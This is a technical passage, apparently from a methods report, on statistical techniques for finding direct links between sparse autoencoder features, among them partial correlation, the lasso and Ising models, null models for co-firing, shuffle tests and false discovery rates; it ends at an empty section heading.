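In code blocks, the bracket feature is active 60% of the time and the semicolon feature 50%. Both are active in 30% of these blocks, as expected if they were independent. They are also independent in the other blocks, where their rates are 10% and 2%. But across all 10,000 blocks, both are active in 318, about three times the 102 expected by chance, and their phi coefficient is 0.24. This association arises entirely because both features are more common in code.

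For three variables, the partial correlation of $x$ and $y$ given $z$ is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

The code feature has a correlation of 0.420 with the bracket feature and 0.572 with the semicolon feature. The numerator is therefore 0.240 − 0.420 × 0.572 = 0, and the link between brackets and semicolons disappears. The links with code remain, with partial correlations of 0.35 for brackets given semicolons and 0.53 for semicolons given brackets.

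The formula is equivalent to running two regressions. The first predicts the bracket feature from the code feature, which gives 0.6 in code blocks and 0.1 elsewhere. Subtracting this prediction from the actual on/off value leaves a residual. The second does the same for the semicolon feature, and the partial correlation is the correlation between the two residuals.

Spurious links from common causes are just as familiar in genetics. In *Introduction to correlation networks*, Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023) explain that two genes on different chromosomes can appear linked when both respond to temperature and the samples come from places with different temperatures.

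### The inverse covariance matrix

With more than three variables, the partial correlation of each pair takes all the others into account. Arenaza, Samengo and Risau-Gusman (2026), in *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models*, give the general formula. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix and $\Omega=\Sigma^{-1}$ is its inverse, called the precision matrix, then

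$$r_{ij\,\cdot\,\text{rest}}=-\frac{\Omega_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Omega_{ii}\,\Omega_{jj}}}.$$

Starting from correlations instead of covariances gives the same result. For brackets, semicolons and code, in that order, the inverse of the correlation matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.21&0&-0.51\\0&1.49&-0.85\\-0.51&-0.85&1.70\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero means that brackets and semicolons have no direct link. Drawing a line between each pair with a nonzero entry gives a network. Arenaza and colleagues describe the ordinary correlation between two variables as a sum of contributions from all the paths that connect them in this network. The only path from brackets to semicolons runs through code, so it accounts for the whole 0.24. A network with few direct links can therefore produce correlations between nearly all pairs.

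In a finite sample, chance makes almost every entry of the inverse slightly different from zero. With fewer samples than variables, the covariance matrix is singular and has no inverse. Feature studies usually have more tokens than features, but a feature that never fires also makes the matrix singular, as do two on/off features that fire on exactly the same tokens. Analysts therefore usually assume that each variable has few direct links.

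### The nodewise lasso and the graphical lasso

The lasso is a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, apply it to one variable at a time:

1. Scale all variables to the same variance, so that units do not affect the result.
2. Choose a variable $a$ and predict it from all the others, using the coefficients $\theta_b$ that minimize
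$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(x_{a,t}-\sum_{b\neq a}\theta_b\,x_{b,t}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{b\neq a}|\theta_b|.$$
3. Record the variables with nonzero coefficients as the neighbours of $a$.
4. Repeat this for every variable.
5. Merge the lists. The strict rule links $a$ and $b$ only if each is on the other's list, while the lenient rule requires only one of the two.

The procedure works because, without the penalty, the coefficient of $b$ is $-\Omega_{ab}/\Omega_{aa}$, which is zero exactly when the partial correlation is zero. The penalty $\lambda$ applies to the size of every coefficient, so a variable stays in the regression only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh its penalty. In the bracket regression, the unpenalized coefficients are 0.42 for code and 0 for semicolons. A penalty of 0.1 lowers the code coefficient to 0.37 and leaves the semicolon coefficient at 0.

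Choosing $\lambda$ by how well the regression predicts new data selects too many neighbours. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove this for a case in which only one pair is linked and the number of variables grows. They propose a larger penalty that limits the probability of joining any two truly separate parts of the network. For 16,384 features, a million independent tokens and a 5% limit, their formula gives $\lambda\approx0.013$, so correlations above about 0.006 can produce links. But the guarantee assumes the data are Gaussian, following a multivariate bell curve. P and Q, the two rare features that co-fired once, have a phi of 0.01, so they would get a link unless other features accounted for that single token.

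The graphical lasso estimates the whole precision matrix at once. It maximizes

$$\log\det\Omega-\operatorname{tr}(S\,\Omega)-\rho\sum_{i,j}|\Omega_{ij}|,$$

where $S$ is the sample covariance matrix. The first two terms measure how well $\Omega$ fits Gaussian data, and the third penalizes large entries. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, solve this problem through a series of regressions. Their algorithm starts with $W=S+\rho I$ as the estimate of the covariance matrix. It then runs a lasso regression of each variable on the others, using the current $W$ in place of the sample covariances among the predictors, and uses the coefficients to update that variable's row and column. After several rounds $W$ stops changing, and its inverse gives the network. Each pair has a single entry, so there are no lists to merge.

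Arenaza and colleagues list three weaknesses of the graphical lasso. It shrinks strong links as much as weak ones, analysts usually have to fit it at many values of $\rho$, and the network can change when the variables are rescaled. The last weakness is severe for unscaled on/off features. A partial correlation of 0.1 between two features that fire on 0.1% of tokens corresponds to a precision entry of about 100, compared with 0.4 for two features that fire half the time, so the penalty on the rare pair is 250 times as large. Scaling all features to equal variance fixes this but can worsen the estimate when some variables have many more links than others, as a general code feature might. Arenaza and colleagues instead propose penalizing partial correlations directly, in a way that barely shrinks the large ones.

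### SPIEC-EASI

SPIEC-EASI combines these regressions with a log-ratio transformation to handle the fixed total in microbiome data. To show why they wanted direct links, Kurtz and colleagues simulated four species in 500 samples, with species 3 influencing the other three. Thresholding the correlations at 0.35 recovers all three true links but adds a false one between species 2 and 4. Raising the threshold to 0.5 removes a true link and keeps the false one. No correlation threshold recovers the network, but thresholding the inverse covariance matrix does.

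SPIEC-EASI adds 1 to every count, applies the centred log-ratio transformation and treats the resulting covariances as those of the log absolute amounts. The user chooses either the nodewise or the graphical lasso. To set the penalty, the method repeatedly draws 80% of the samples, builds networks at a range of penalties, and selects the penalty at which the links vary least between draws. Chen and colleagues note that SPIEC-EASI ignores uncertainty in the measured proportions.

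*Bioinformatic tools for microbiome analysis* calls SPIEC-EASI the most widely used network method that accounts for the fixed total, but analysts usually remove rare species before they run it. Kurtz and colleagues based their larger simulations on 205 species that each appeared in at least 37% of samples. *Aging-dependent skin microbiome alterations across body sites in a United Kingdom cohort* kept only species found in more than 30% of samples, because too many rare species can make the network impossible to interpret. Large networks are still possible. *DGCNN approach links metagenome-derived taxon and functional information* ran the nodewise version on 12,902 species, but only included species with a count of at least 5 in 50 or more samples.

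A 30% filter on features counted by token would remove A, B and nearly every other feature in the dictionary. Without a filter, the added constant makes the data for mostly inactive features nearly binary, so SPIEC-EASI would be little more than a partial correlation between binary variables.

### Where conditional methods fail

Two variables are conditionally independent if, once all the remaining variables are known, knowing one tells you nothing more about the other. For Gaussian data, this is equivalent to a partial correlation of zero. Loh and Wainwright (2013), in *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models*, proved that the inverse covariance matrix also identifies the links between on/off variables if the network is a tree (has no loops), as in the code example. In their example of four on/off variables linked in a ring, however, every entry of the inverse is nonzero, even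 for opposite corners, which have no direct link. The error is small, since the false partial correlation works out at about 0.003, compared with 0.10 for the true links.

The error can be much larger when an effect requires two causes together. Suppose a feature for Python code and a feature for error messages are each active in 10% of blocks, independently. Two other features, for file paths and line numbers, are each active only in blocks where both causes are present, and in half of those. These two features are independent given the causes, but their partial correlation is 0.45, barely below their ordinary correlation of 0.50. It stays high because linear regression adds the effects of Python code and error messages and cannot represent an effect that needs both. The opposite error is also possible, because two features that are positively associated in code and negatively associated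 in prose can have a partial correlation of zero.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested their method on data with added extreme values and found only slightly more false links. Such data are much closer to Gaussian than the activations of features that are inactive on 99.9% of tokens, so the test is weak evidence that false links would stay rare here.

A fixed total makes the covariance matrix singular. In a TopK autoencoder that always keeps 50 features, each feature's on/off value equals 50 minus the sum of all the others. The others therefore predict it perfectly, leaving no residual, so the partial correlation is undefined. Centred log-ratios have the same problem because they always sum to zero. A lasso still returns a network, and the fixed total probably distorts it only slightly when the dictionary is large. With 16,384 features, using the fixed total to predict one feature would require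 a coefficient of about −1 on each of the other 16,383, and the penalty would far outweigh the better prediction. A router with eight experts needs only seven such coefficients, so the fixed total could dominate the result.

A real link can vanish from a partial correlation network when training has stored the same concept in two near-duplicate features. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.5 with each of two near-copies, which have a correlation of 0.98 with each other. Its partial correlation with either copy, given the other, is only 0.06, because the two copies carry almost the same information. A lasso tends to keep one copy, and small changes in the sample can determine which. Finding near-duplicates with a score such as Jaccard and merging them before the analysis avoids most of this problem.

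Conditioning on a common effect creates links between unrelated features. Suppose that features for cats and dogs are each active in 1% of blocks, independently, and that a general feature for pets is active whenever either one is. The correlation between cats and dogs is zero, but their partial correlation given pets is −0.99, because if the pets feature is active and the cats feature is not, the dogs feature must be. A dictionary with both general and specific features could contain many such triples, and a method that conditions on every feature conditions on the common effect in each of them.

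General features can cause errors in the lasso in another way. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that their method keeps adding false neighbours, however large the sample, if a variable with no direct link is too good a substitute for the true ones. Suppose a feature depends on two specific features, and a general feature is the sum of 0.6 times each and some unrelated variation. A coefficient of 1 on the general feature can then replace coefficients of 0.6 on both specific ones, which total 1.2. Because the lasso penalizes the total absolute size of the coefficients, the general feature enters the regression without any direct link.

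Partial correlation cannot remove the effect of a cause that is missing from the data. Without the code feature, brackets and semicolons would keep their correlation of 0.24. Controlling for a feature that tracks its concept imperfectly removes only part of the effect. The partial correlation between brackets and semicolons would be 0.07 if the code feature missed a fifth of the code blocks at random, and 0.14 if it missed half. Document topic, author and source can also make features correlate, and a dictionary may not have an accurate feature for any of them.

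If the analyst has recorded such a cause, they can include it as another variable. FlashWeave, a microbiome program for large datasets, includes information about the samples alongside the species. *High-Dimensional Covariate-Dependent Discrete Graphical Models and Dynamic Ising Models* (2025) also lets the links themselves change with a measured variable. For text, that variable could be the collection a document comes from.

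### Logistic and Ising models

Models designed for on/off data avoid the assumption that effects add up linearly. The standard one is the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. With each feature coded as 0 or 1, it assigns to a pattern $x$ of active and silent features the probability

$$P(x)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i\,x_i+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,x_i\,x_j\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ mainly sets how often feature $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ describes the direct link between features $i$ and $j$, and equals their log odds ratio when all the other features stay fixed. Brackets and semicolons have a log odds ratio of 1.8 across all blocks, but exactly zero both within code and outside it, so their coupling is zero. The model can also represent the file paths and line numbers without a false link, because effects that add on the log-odds scale can make a feature likely only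 when both causes are present.

The difficulty lies in $Z$, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. As *Transfer Learning in High-dimensional Ising Models* (2026) notes, it is a sum over $2^p$ patterns for $p$ variables, or about $10^{30}$ patterns for only 100 features. Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, avoid it by modelling one feature at a time:

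$$P(x_j=1\mid\text{all others})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-h_j-\sum_{k\neq j}J_{jk}\,x_k\right)}.$$

This is an ordinary logistic regression. Adding the lasso penalty and merging the neighbour lists gives an on/off counterpart of Meinshausen and Bühlmann's method.

Ravikumar and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed to recover the network grows as $d^3\log p$, where $d$ is the largest number of neighbours of any variable. Increasing a dictionary from 16,384 to 131,072 features raises $\log p$ by only about a fifth, but doubling $d$ multiplies the number of samples needed by eight. The proof assumes that samples are independent and that each carries at least a minimum amount of information about the links. Samples carry less of this information as features become rarer, so the formula is of little use for estimating how many tokens a sparse dictionary needs. *High-Dimensional Covariate-Dependent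 Discrete Graphical Models and Dynamic Ising Models* used between 10,000 and 100,000 simulated samples to estimate a model with only 100 variables.

Sparse tokens also take much less computation because zeros can be skipped. Ravikumar and colleagues give a worst-case computing time of order $np^3$ when there are more samples than variables, which is about $2\times10^{21}$ operations for a million tokens and 131,072 features. But with 134 active features per token, a regression processes only 134 million nonzero values in each pass through the data. A hundred passes for every feature take about $2\times10^{15}$ operations, which is feasible on a modern server. *Scalable network reconstruction in subquadratic time* (2024) reduces the work further by not examining every pair.

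The linear methods have different bottlenecks. After computing the covariances, the nodewise lasso doesn't need the tokens again. The graphical lasso must hold and update the full matrix, which for 131,072 features has 17 billion entries and needs 137 gigabytes in double precision. *Topology Identification and Inference over Graphs* (Mateos, Shen et al., 2025) reports that good algorithms solve sparse problems with thousands of variables within a few minutes, but 131,072 features is well beyond that size.

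The scarcity of co-firings is a bigger obstacle than computing time. Most pairs co-fire only a few times in millions of tokens, and conditional methods must use those few cases to separate a direct link from all the possible indirect explanations. If two features never co-fire, the estimated coupling is minus infinity, like the log odds ratio, unless a penalty keeps it finite.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) fitted an Ising model to sparse autoencoder features from Llama 3.1 8B to find groups of features that together represent a graded or cyclical concept, such as temperature or the days of the week. Features that cover different days rarely fire together, so the researchers looked for strong negative couplings as well as positive ones. They compared measures on three features each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings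 separated the three groups clearly, but Pearson correlation did not.

A simple measure, the share of one feature's firings on which another also fires, did about as well as the couplings, although it does not adjust for other features. The comparison, which covered only nine features, therefore provides no evidence that the adjustment helped. Bhalla and colleagues also warn that features responding to several unrelated things blur the couplings, and they regard grouping features this way as a workaround.

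Conditional mutual information makes no assumption about how effects combine. It is the mutual information between two features at each setting of the conditioning variables, averaged over those settings:

$$I(A;B\mid C)=\sum_c P(c)\sum_{a,b}P(a,b\mid c)\log\frac{P(a,b\mid c)}{P(a\mid c)\,P(b\mid c)}.$$

Conditional mutual information is zero exactly when $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent. For brackets and semicolons, mutual information falls from 0.021 nats to zero after conditioning on code. The drawback is that $m$ on/off conditioning variables have $2^m$ settings. Twenty of them have more than a million settings, so a million tokens would provide only about one token per setting.

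Conditioning on one feature at a time needs less data, but 16,384 features yield 2.2 trillion combinations of a pair and a third feature. Ravikumar and colleagues note that an earlier method, which uses conditional entropies to search all possible sets of neighbours, takes time that grows at least as fast as $p^{d+1}$ for $p$ features with up to $d$ neighbours each. For 16,384 features with up to three neighbours each, that is about $7\times10^{16}$ steps.

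Conditional mutual information is therefore best for checking a few selected links against a specific suspected cause. The link between question-and-answer text and software in the Pile is a good candidate because the Pile records which documents come from StackExchange. An analyst could measure the link separately inside and outside StackExchange without using a feature to identify its documents.

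## Telling links from chance among millions of pairs

Every pair of features has an association score, even if the features are unrelated. To decide which scores justify a link, an analyst needs both a null model of what the data would look like without any association and a correction for the number of pairs.

A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs. Suppose every feature fires at random on 100 of 1,000,000 independent tokens, as often as P and Q did. A pair then co-fires 0.01 times on average, but about 1.3 million pairs co-fire at least once, 6,500 at least twice and 21 at least three times, all by chance.

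The probability that a given pair co-fires at all is about 0.01, so a conventional 5% test would report all 1.3 million pairs that do. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests to keep the chance of any false link below 5%. For 134 million pairs, the threshold is $3.73\times10^{-10}$. The probability of four or more co-firings is $3.66\times10^{-10}$, so four are just enough to report a link.

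### The hypergeometric null model

These probabilities come from counting. Suppose A fires on $n_A$ of $N$ tokens. If B is unrelated to A, its $n_B$ firings are equally likely to fall on any of the $\binom{N}{n_B}$ possible sets of tokens. A set that overlaps with A exactly $k$ times contains $k$ of the tokens where A fires and $n_B-k$ of those where A is silent. Dividing the number of such sets by the total gives the hypergeometric distribution:

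$$P(X=k)=\frac{\binom{n_A}{k}\binom{N-n_A}{n_B-k}}{\binom{N}{n_B}}.$$

The p-value for attraction is the sum of these probabilities from the observed count upwards, and the p-value for avoidance is the sum from the observed count downwards. Statisticians call this Fisher's exact test. Ecologists often call it Veech's model, after the biologist who derived it in 2013 by counting the ways to arrange two species among sites. Mainali and colleagues extend this distribution in their 2022 paper on the affinity index and trace it to Christiaan Huygens's work on gambling in 1657.

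They also list its four assumptions: all sites are equally likely to host a species, the two species choose sites independently, the totals are fixed, and the observations contain no errors. The first assumption causes the most trouble for text.

Approximations to this distribution can fail badly for rare features. One co-firing between P and Q is 9.9 standard deviations above the expected 0.01. The common chi-squared test, which assumes a bell curve, converts this into a p-value of about $10^{-23}$, when the true probability is 0.01, so all 1.3 million chance pairs would pass the corrected threshold. The Poisson approximation is much better, but it gives four co-firings a p-value of $4.1\times10^{-10}$, which is above the threshold, so it would require five.

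Hypergeometric p-values based on small counts move in steps, so they cannot be spread evenly between 0 and 1, even for unrelated pairs. Chung and colleagues object that the p-values are inaccurate because they were unevenly spread in a simulation of unrelated species that each occupied about half of 200 sites. The most likely overlap in that simulation has a probability of about 0.11, so the steps are large. If the p-value includes the observed overlap, the test reports false links less often than its stated rate because of these steps.

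### Significance and strength

The table shows how many co-firings two equally frequent features need to pass the corrected threshold in a million tokens.

| Firings of each feature | Expected co-firings | Co-firings needed | Observed / expected | Phi |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 3 | 30,000 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 4 | 400 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 13 | 13 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 168 | 1.7 | 0.007 |
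| 100,000 | 10,000 | about 10,560 | 1.06 | 0.006 |

Two features that each fire 100 times and co-fire four times are significantly associated, although each is silent on 96% of the tokens where the other fires. For features that fire on a tenth of all tokens, co-firing 6% more often than expected by chance is enough for significance. With more text, even weaker associations become significant. In 100 million tokens, two features that each fire on 0.01% of tokens are significantly associated if they co-fire 13 times, which gives a phi of only 0.0012. A p-value measures how poorly chance explains a count, so ranking links by p-value favours pairs with more data over pairs with a stronger association.

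Subtracting the expected count from the observed one does not solve this. *Combining Statistical Tools and Ecological Assessments in the Study of Biodeterioration Patterns*, which applies Veech's model to the organisms growing on temples at Angkor, compares pairs by dividing this difference by the number of sites, which gives the covariance of the on/off data. The covariance is only 0.0005 for A and B, but 0.0006 for two features that each fire on a tenth of tokens and fire together only 6% more often than expected by chance. Analysts should therefore use the p-value to decide whether a pair deserves attention, and report its strength with one of the scores suited to the question.

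### The flawed null for Jaccard

A null model with the wrong firing rates can reverse the sign of a link. In 2017, Mainali and colleagues found this flaw in the standard test for the Jaccard index, which assumes that every species occupies half of the sites. Under that assumption, a site is equally likely to have both species, only the first or only the second. Unrelated species should then share a third of the sites that have at least one of them, and the test calculates the probability of $a$ shared sites out of $n$ occupied ones as

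$$P(a)=\binom{n}{a}\left(\tfrac13\right)^a\left(\tfrac23\right)^{n-a}.$$

At least one of A and B is active on 10,500 tokens, so the expected number of co-firings under this test is 3,500. The test would treat the observed 500 as overwhelming evidence of a negative association, even though the features co-fire fifty times as often as they would by chance. The test makes the opposite error for common features. Two unrelated features that each appear in 80% of documents have a Jaccard index of 0.67, which the test would report as a strong positive association.

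The hypergeometric null avoids both errors because it uses each pair's actual totals. Mainali and colleagues found that it closely matched the results of 100,000 random placements of two species. They also found that ten of 41 publications citing the original test had used the faulty null to judge significance.

They then tested all 844,350 pairs of skin bacteria with a Bonferroni correction and found significant links in 66.4% of pairs with Jaccard and 48.3% with phi. They attribute the difference to the way phi treats joint absences, but it must come from the different null distributions they used for the two measures. With fixed totals, Jaccard and phi both rise with every additional shared site, so the same exact test must give them the same p-value.

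All the significant links were positive. Some samples may have suited many bacteria, or revealed more of them, which would violate the assumption that all sites are alike. This explanation is much more likely than two thirds of all pairs of skin bacteria benefiting each other.

### Pairs that can never show a link

The absence of negative links also has a statistical cause. If two features never co-fire, the p-value for avoidance is the probability of zero co-firings, which is about $e^{-E}$ when the expected number is $E$. This is below 5% only if $E$ is at least 3.0, and below the corrected threshold only if it is at least 21.7. In a million tokens, two equally frequent features would each have to fire about 1,730 times to reach the first value, which applies to a single test, or 4,660 times to reach the second, which applies to a search through all pairs. A and B, with an expected count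 of 10, could not show avoidance in a search through all pairs. For two features that each fire on 0.01% of tokens, that search would require about 2.2 billion independent tokens to detect avoidance.

Cougoul and colleagues call a pair testable if its most extreme possible overlap would be significant. They simulated species whose prevalence followed the uneven distribution found in real microbiomes. Even at an uncorrected 5% level, more than half of the pairs could never show a significant negative association. With the largest proportion of rare species, this share rose to more than 90%. Collecting more samples also increased the share, because larger surveys detect more rare species. A feature dictionary, however, has a fixed size, so more text makes more of its pairs testable.

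Attraction can be tested with much less data. If two features fire once each, on the same token, the p-value is one in a million, which is too large to pass the corrected threshold. If they fire twice each, on the same two tokens, the p-value is $2\times10^{-12}$ and they pass easily. This second p-value is valid only if the two tokens are independent, which is doubtful if they come from the same sentence.

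Cougoul and colleagues propose removing untestable pairs, rather than every species or feature below a fixed firing rate as many analysts do, because whether a pair can be tested depends on how often both members occur. In a million tokens, a feature with 100 firings and one with 100,000 are expected to fire together 10 times by chance, which is enough to show avoidance in a single test. Two features with 1,000 firings each are expected to fire together only once, which is too few. Removing features with fewer than 1,000 firings would therefore discard the first pair and keep the second.

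In simulations with 300 species and 300 samples, about 70% of pairs were not testable in both directions. Removing them raised the area under the curve (the probability that a method ranks a true link above a false one) from below 0.8 to above 0.9. Dropping the rarest species to remove at least as many pairs gave lower values. However, Cougoul and colleagues scored only the remaining pairs, so part of the gain may come from leaving out the hardest cases.

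For features, filtering the two directions separately is better. Requiring pairs to pass both filters would discard most pairs of rare features, including exact duplicates. A minimum expected count has the same drawback. *Host species and environment drivers of ectoparasite community of rodents* excludes pairs with an expected co-occurrence below 1. Among features that each fire 100 times in a million tokens, this rule would exclude every pair, even one that co-fired all 100 times.

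### Why tokens are not independent

The calculations so far treat a million tokens as a million separate trials, but words and features occur in bursts. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) describes the linguist Kenneth Church's finding that if a topical word has probability $p$ of occurring in a text, it occurs twice with probability of about $p/2$, whereas independence would give $p^2$. A word found in one text in a thousand therefore occurs twice in about one text in two thousand, not one in a million. According to *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015), rarer words are generally burstier. If features behave similarly, treating tokens as separate trials is least accurate for the features with the least data.

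Inside language models, the dependence extends over long distances. Luo and colleagues found that in natural documents, the activation vector's alignment with a feature's direction fell roughly as d^−0.32, where d is the number of tokens since the feature fired. At that rate, the alignment 100 tokens after the firing would be about 23% of its value one token after. In the control text made of unrelated sentences, the exponent was about −0.9, which would leave less than 2%. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation vector.

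Bursts leave the expected number of co-firings unchanged but make large counts much more common. Suppose the million tokens come from 1,000 documents of equal length, and each feature's 100 firings fall in five random documents, 20 in each. An unrelated pair still has an expected count of 0.01. Most pairs share no document, but two features that share one have an expected count of 0.4 within it. About 1,700 unrelated pairs would reach four co-firings, compared with 0.05 under the hypergeometric null.

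### What to shuffle

Shuffling the data can produce a null model that includes such bursts. The analyst rearranges one feature's activations relative to the other's, recomputes the score and repeats this many times. What the analyst rearranges determines which explanations count as chance.

Suppose A's 1,000 firings all fall in 20 of the 1,000 documents, 50 in each, and B's 10,000 firings fall in the same 20 documents, 500 in each. These 20 documents belong to a topic with 40 documents. The table compares the observed 500 co-firings with the average number after each kind of shuffle.

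| Shuffle | Keeps | Destroys | Average co-firings |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Single tokens | Firing rates | Bursts, shared topics, shared documents, token alignment | 10 |
| Whole documents | Firing rates, bursts | Shared topics, shared documents, token alignment | 10 |
| Documents within a topic | Firing rates, bursts, shared topics | Shared documents, token alignment | 250 |
| Shifts within each document | Firing rates, bursts, shared topics, shared documents | Token alignment | 500 |

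A and B co-fire fifty times as often as expected across the whole corpus because they share a topic, twice as often as expected within that topic because they favour the same documents, and exactly as often as expected within a document because they do not favour the same tokens. All three ratios are correct, each for a different null. An analyst looking for topics would keep this link, while one looking for near-duplicates should reject it.

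Shuffling single tokens reproduces the hypergeometric null, so the formula can be used instead. Ecologists also use a stricter version that keeps the number of species at each site fixed. *Temporal dynamics in animal community assembly during post-logging succession in boreal forest* compares it with a version that treats all sites as equally suitable. For a TopK autoencoder, the stricter version would preserve the fixed number of active features per token, but it would not account for bursts.

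An analyst can shift one feature's activations along the text, wrapping any that run past the end back to the beginning. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) uses such shifts to test whether two neurons fire in synchrony. The shift preserves the feature's bursts almost exactly. Shifting within each document also preserves which documents the two features share, while a long shift through the whole corpus disrupts their overlap in documents and topics.

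Short shifts are a problem because a burst may still overlap with its original position. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), which relates brain recordings to speech, shows that the shifted signals then remain partly aligned. Recordings shorter than a few minutes allow too few sufficiently different shifts for a test. A short document containing one long burst has the same problem.

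Shift tests also need the shifted series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, proved that under this condition a suitably designed test keeps false positives below the stated rate for any measure of association. Lubana and colleagues found that correlations between a model's activation vectors change with position in the text, so this guarantee may not hold for features.

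Computing every possible shift is fast, but the p-values are coarse. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026)* evaluates all shifts of a sequence of length $L$ at once and calculates

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of nonzero shifts scoring at least as high as the original}}{L}.$$

With a million tokens, the smallest possible p-value is one in a million, far above the corrected threshold for 134 million pairs. Random shuffles have the same limitation, and reaching that threshold would take about 2.7 billion of them. Chung and colleagues suggest pooling the null scores of many pairs to get finer p-values. For features, the pooled pairs should have similar firing rates and burstiness, because the null distribution depends on both.

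Swapping whole documents to estimate chance preserves everything that happens inside each one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, use this comparison to measure how consistently a feature recurs in a document. They calculate the probability that a feature fires in both of two adjacent chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, then subtract the same probability for chunks of matching lengths from different documents. The model processes each chunk separately and cannot carry information between them, so any surplus must come from what the texts have in common.

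Wang and colleagues compare each feature with itself, but the method extends to pairs by counting how often feature A fires in one chunk and feature B in the next. Their score is a difference between two probabilities, so rare features cannot score highly. A feature that fires in 1% of chunks cannot score above about 0.01, however consistently it recurs. The ratio of the two probabilities would be more informative for links between features of different rarity.

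**Documents within a topic.** Ecologists restrict shuffling in a similar way to separate shared habitat from other reasons species occur together. *Ecological dependencies make remote reef fish communities most vulnerable to coral loss* shuffles each species' locations 1,000 times, but only among reefs that are in regions where it occurs and have a climate it tolerates. In the Pile, an analyst could swap documents only within the same source, such as StackExchange or GitHub. If a link is strong compared with unrestricted shuffles but disappears compared with these, the source explains it.

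If the topics are too broad, part of the common cause remains and can still produce spurious links, but if they are too narrow, the shuffled data resemble the original so closely that few links stand out. Defining topics by the features under study is also risky, because the null then includes the association the analyst wants to test.

### False discovery rates

The Bonferroni correction is strict because it guards against even one false link. In a network with thousands of links, a few errors may be acceptable. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false links among those reported. The usual way to control it, which the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, is to sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that satisfies

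$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share. The analyst then reports the first $i$ pairs.

In the example with 100 independent firings per feature, chance produces about 21 pairs with three or more co-firings. With $q=10\%$, three co-firings are therefore enough if at least 210 pairs have three or more. Chance produces about 6,500 pairs with two or more, so two co-firings are enough only if about 65,000 pairs have two or more. The required number of co-firings therefore depends on how many real links the dictionary contains.

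Chung and colleagues applied a related method to 53 bird species on 28 islands of Vanuatu. At a 10% false discovery rate, they found 374 significant links among 1,378 pairs, so about 37 may be false. They estimated that only 24% of all pairs were truly independent. Many associations were apparently too weak to detect with 28 islands, so the lack of a significant link was poor evidence that two species were unrelated.

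A false discovery rate is only as reliable as the null used to compute it. Suppose 50,000 pairs co-fire at least three times. Under the hypergeometric null, 21 of them would be due to chance, a false discovery rate of 0.04%. If each feature's firings are concentrated in five documents, as in the earlier example, chance produces about 22,000 such pairs and the rate is 44%. An analyst can estimate the number of chance pairs directly by shuffling the document order separately for each feature, which breaks the alignment within every pair at once, and counting the pairs that still co-fire at least three times.

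The pairs are also not independent, because each feature belongs to 16,383 of them. One feature that fires in long bursts can create many false links at once. The false discovery rate is an average over repeated samples, so the share of false links in a particular network may be considerably higher or lower.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the false discovery rate differently, using knockoffs, which are artificial features that mimic the correlations among the real ones but have no relation to the outcome beyond what the real features explain. A real feature counts as a discovery only if it clearly outperforms its knockoff. The paper looks for features that predict a label, not for links between features. It also first keeps only the features with the highest average activation, which would remove most rare ones.

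### Stability under resampling

Repeated subsampling, which SPIEC-EASI uses to set its penalty, can also show how much each link depends on the particular texts sampled. The analyst builds networks from random halves of the data and records how often each link appears.

The draws should consist of whole documents. If all 500 co-firings of A and B came from one document, a random half of the tokens would contain about 250 of them, and the link would appear in every draw. If whole documents were drawn instead, the link would appear only half the time, which would show that it depends on a single text.

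A stable link can still be spurious. StackExchange pages in the Pile create a link between question-and-answer text and software, and this link would appear in nearly every subsample. Subsampling cannot reveal a bias that affects the whole corpus, or an error in the null model that recurs in every draw. Testing the link on text from another source is more informative, since a different collection may not combine the same topics.

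An unstable link can also be real. In a million tokens, a pair with four co-firings, each in a different document, just passes the corrected threshold. A random half of the documents would contain all four only about 6% of the time, and the pair would fail with three or fewer. Requiring links to appear in most subsamples therefore removes many rare links, whether or not they are real.

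## Simulations in which the true links are known

Null models and resampling can show that a link is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that it reflects the relation an analyst is looking for. To test that, researchers simulate data with known links and count how many a method recovers. Sensitivity is the share of true links that the method finds, precision is the share of reported links that are true, and specificity is the share of unlinked pairs that the method leaves unlinked.

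A method can have high specificity but low precision when few pairs are linked. A set of 100 species has 4,950 pairs. If 100 of these are linked, a method that finds every link and has a specificity of 95% also reports about 240 false ones, so its precision is only 29%. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, even a specificity of 99.9% would produce up to about 134,000 false links.

### Planted correlations

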